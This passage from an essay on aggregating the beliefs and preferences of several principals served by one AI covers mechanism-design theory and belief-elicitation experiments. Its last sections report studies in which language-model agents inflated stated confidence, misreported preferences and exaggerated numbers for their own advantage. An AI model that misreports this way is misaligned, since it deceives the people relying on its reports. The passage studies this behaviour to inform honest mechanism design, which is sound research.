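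When principals do hold private evidence, the AI may badly misread their reports. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and the AI asks how likely it is that exactly one of them drew white. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so both report 90%. Averaging also gives 90%. But an AI that knew how they got their evidence would realise that both must have drawn white, so the true answer is zero. Alice and Bob would realise this too if they heard each other's answers. So the AI has to know what the principals have already told each other to interpret their reports.

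If principals don't know each other's beliefs or utilities, their incentive to be honest has to depend on what they expect of one another. Bayesian incentive compatibility assumes that they all agree on the distribution of types. Choosing this distribution is the prior-selection problem, and a wrong choice can give principals an incentive to lie.

The earlier example of balanced-budget payments shows how. The AI treats stakes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 as equally likely, and it charges Alice 0.233 for claiming 0.9 instead of 0.5. If her stake is 0.5 and she agrees with the AI about Bob's likely stakes, the false claim raises her chance of winning by one third. That is worth 0.167 to her, less than the charge, so she is honest. But if she thinks Bob almost never has a stake of 0.1, the claim raises her chance by nearly one half, which is worth almost 0.25, so she lies. She lies whenever she thinks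 the chance that Bob has the lowest stake is below about 7%.

The AI can't solve this by asking the principals for the distribution, because each would describe one that favoured them. They could instead agree in advance on shared data and a measure of fit, and let the AI use whichever probabilities fit the data best. That could work for preferences that leave a long record, such as how often a firm has needed extra computing power, but not for a rival state's intentions in a crisis it has never faced.

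The AI could check how well principals know each other's views by asking them separately about past decisions, where a lie would gain them nothing. If their accounts matched, it could reasonably rely on mutual knowledge in similar decisions. But the proof requires a third principal, so it would not apply to two states even if they passed this test.

### The case against settling bets

Under the likelihood-updated rule, each principal expects to benefit from its own beliefs. The group could instead form a single set of beliefs and a single set of values, as a rational person would. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that such a group's decisions are always Pareto efficient only if it takes its beliefs from one member, a dictator. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only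 on their values, and that the group adopts any belief they all share.

In the cake example, if the robot has a single probability for red, the colour gives it no reason to favour either principal, so it won't carry out the bet that both want. The likelihood-updated rule avoids the theorem by tying each principal's utilities to that principal's own beliefs.

Mongin would give up efficiency instead. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the country's traditions and expect the bridge to sweep them away, while the rest love those traditions and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on the conclusion for conflicting reasons. He argues that an impartial observer needs reasons to rank one option above another, and that bare preferences aren't reasons. The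 observer has only the people's own reasons to rely on, and here those conflict. The unanimous preference therefore doesn't oblige the observer to support the bridge, though it isn't an argument against the bridge either.

Mongin shows that if two people satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, but assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for conflicting reasons.

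Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a grimmer example, in which two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Even at 85%, the expected utility of fighting is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for each of them, so both prefer to fight. An AI that gave them equal weight and followed the likelihood-updated rule would arrange the duel.

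*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* offers a test that separates bets from other agreements. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and some single set of probabilities would lead all of them to prefer it. The bet on the cake fails the second condition, because Alice would prefer it to splitting only if red were more than 2/3 likely, and Bob only if red were less than 1/3 likely.

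Some deals between people with different beliefs do pass. Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will make $10 million, but she won't risk $1 million of her own money on it. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he can afford the risk and provides the money in return for half the profit. Both would also agree to this deal if they shared Agnes's beliefs, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

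To run the test, the AI needs the principals' utilities and their consent, but not their beliefs. An equivalent version requires that, for every way of weighting the people affected, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. The bet on the cake fails because, with equal weights, it lowers the total whatever the colour.

The test can be too lenient. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. Each has 2 units and can invest them in a joint project. It pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and 4 to each in state 3. If the states were equally likely, each would expect 2.33, so the project passes, although both are sure that state 3 won't happen.

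Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test in which everyone must gain according to each person's beliefs. The project fails this test because Abigail's beliefs imply that Bart will get nothing. However, to apply the test, the AI has to ask people for their beliefs, and those who want it to approve a deal may misreport them. Even the original test may be too strict when people are too unsure to assign exact probabilities, as Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*.

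### New rewards for lying

If the robot always splits the cake, nobody can gain by lying about its colour. But a ban on bets gives Alice and Bob a reason to disguise a bet as a trade. Suppose Alice claims to enjoy only red cake and Bob claims to enjoy only green. A policy that gives red cake to her and green cake to him then passes the no-betting test. If the two colours are equally likely, each would appear to expect 15 from this policy and only 10 from splitting. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, the fruit swap described earlier is mathematically the same as a bet on oil prices, except that the differences between the parties are interpreted as tastes in the swap and as beliefs in the bet. Since Alice and Bob both want the bet, neither has a reason to expose the other's lie.

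Most decisions also depend on the facts, so the AI needs probabilities from somewhere. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler replace the Pareto condition with a weaker one, which requires the group to be indifferent between two options only when every member is indifferent and all members agree on the probability of each outcome under both options. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. This brings back the averaging that led the joint fund's owners to exaggerate.

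Averaging can also reward someone who controls when evidence arrives. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows this with a version of the duel in which the second man may have a better weapon. The second man also no longer minds losing, so the two men's values average 0.5 for a win by the first man and −2 for a win by the second.

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has better weapon |
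|---|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's beliefs | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

They then learn that there is no better weapon. If the AI averages their beliefs before updating on this news, the chance that the first man is stronger becomes 83%, and the duel is worth 0.08 to the group. If each man updates first and the AI then averages, the chance is only 72%, and the duel is worth −0.19. Anyone who can delay the news until after the averaging can therefore get the duel approved.

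Dietrich's solution is geometric averaging, which multiplies the probabilities, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The result is the same whether the group averages or updates first. But geometric averaging makes exaggeration worse. Suppose the joint fund's owners believe 90% and 10%, and the second reports honestly. The first can bring the group to 90% by reporting 99.9%, and the second can then bring it back to 10% by reporting less than 0.002%. Each can always outdo the other, so they never reach an equilibrium.

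The AI could avoid these problems by making its own forecasts from shared data. The principals would then have nothing to gain by misreporting their beliefs. But they would have to accept forecasts they disagreed with, and they might compete over who trains the forecaster and which data it uses.

Whether the AI should settle bets depends partly on what the principals could get without sharing it. Mongin asks what an impartial observer should endorse, while Critch and Russell want an agreement that rivals will sign. If Alice and Bob could each get 22 on their own, splitting the cake for 20 each wouldn't persuade them to cooperate, but a bet that each values at 27 would. If they could get only 15 each alone, they wouldn't need the bet. Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the principals are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. In the grid experiment described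 earlier, the losing principal's expectations fell sharply once the bet was settled.

### What people report

Economists have tested whether people report honestly when a rule makes honesty their best policy. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a red urn had been selected instead of a blue one, then asked them how likely red was. The students only had to repeat the figure, so the researchers knew what an honest answer would be.

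Each report determined the student's chance of winning $8. A report of *q* gave a chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. Honest reporting gives the best overall chance of winning, so anyone who wants the prize should prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk.

Students who saw the exact chances for each report often gave answers too close to 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), put the error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Students who received no figures about the incentives made far fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias. In another group, false reports started at the same low rate and increased as feedback revealed the incentives. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards 50%, but false reports remained common.

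Part of the reason may be that mistakes lower the chance of winning so little. If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time. If the urn is blue, the false report also raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%, which may seem worth the small overall loss. When the researchers offered the same pairs of chances without asking about beliefs, most students still didn't choose the best pair.

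In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) found that the original results held up across different settings and tasks. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of similar experiments, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

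These students had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Their errors show that a proof that lying doesn't help is no guarantee of honest reports, but they don't show that people will find the lies that would help them under other rules. The storable-vote experiments suggest that people can manage simple strategies, since participants achieved some of the predicted gains.

### What language models report

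Principals may also leave their reporting to AI agents. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of six language-model agents. Each agent produced a contribution to a task and stated its confidence in it, and a coordinator picked the two most confident. When the agents learned that selection would benefit them, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request. Adding a Brier score cut the increase to 7 points.

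Many agents still exaggerated enough to get selected. An agent near the cutoff can win a place with a small exaggeration that reduces accuracy very little. The same weakness let the forecaster in Boutilier's example profit by misleading the mayor. The table gives the share of agents whose exaggeration took them past the cutoff. In some tests, the agents could see the expected payoff from each possible report.

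| What the agents earned | No payoffs shown | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection only | 95.8% | – |
| Benefit of selection and a Brier score | 51.6% | 75.3% |
| Brier score, with the benefit cancelled out | – | 2.1% |
| The same, with a VCG-style charge and a reward for useful contributions | – | 0.8% |

Boutilier's remedy is to cancel the benefit of selection, and it almost eliminated the problem. Judging from the figures, better calculation also makes agents more honest when honesty benefits them and less honest when it doesn't. But Zhou and colleagues assume that the coordinator controls the benefit of selection and knows exactly how much it is worth. Even a small benefit left out of the calculation can bring back lying near the cutoff. A shared AI can't make this assumption, because its principals care about what its decisions do in the outside world.

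Models can differ greatly under the same incentives. In the auction in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The outcome was efficient in every trial with both models, so the false bids did no damage, but they might in a closer contest.

Other models misreported to their own advantage. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared two procedures for assigning agents to partners according to their stated preferences. One was the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to those who rank a partner first, so an agent can gain by ranking a realistic choice first. Agents that knew everyone's preferences and misreported their own under this procedure got better partners and left others with worse ones. Under the second procedure, a modified form of deferred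 acceptance, few agents gained by misreporting.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) examined a simpler kind of exaggeration. Eight models played a game in which a sender knows a number and wants a receiver to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. In theory, the sender should reveal only which of several ranges contains the number. Over 39,569 calls, models without further guidance instead reported the true number plus the fixed amount. A receiver who had learned this habit could subtract the amount and recover the true number.

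When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory called for, reasoning models worked them out and used them, while the other models never did. This left the sender worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons because the receiver had already learned how the sender reported. Honesty would have worked better. An AI that knew its principals' habits could likewise correct for exaggeration, until a principal noticed the correction and exaggerated more.

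None of these experiments had principals report both their beliefs and their utilities to an AI whose decisions mattered to them. A more direct test would have pairs of people play the cake example for real money, on a question they already disagreed about. The researchers would first record each person's beliefs in a separate task, then ask for them again under the likelihood-updated rule. Some pairs would get only an explanation of the rule, and others would also get advice from a language model on what to report. If the advised pairs lied much more often, experiments with unaided people would be a poor guide to how firms and states will behave.
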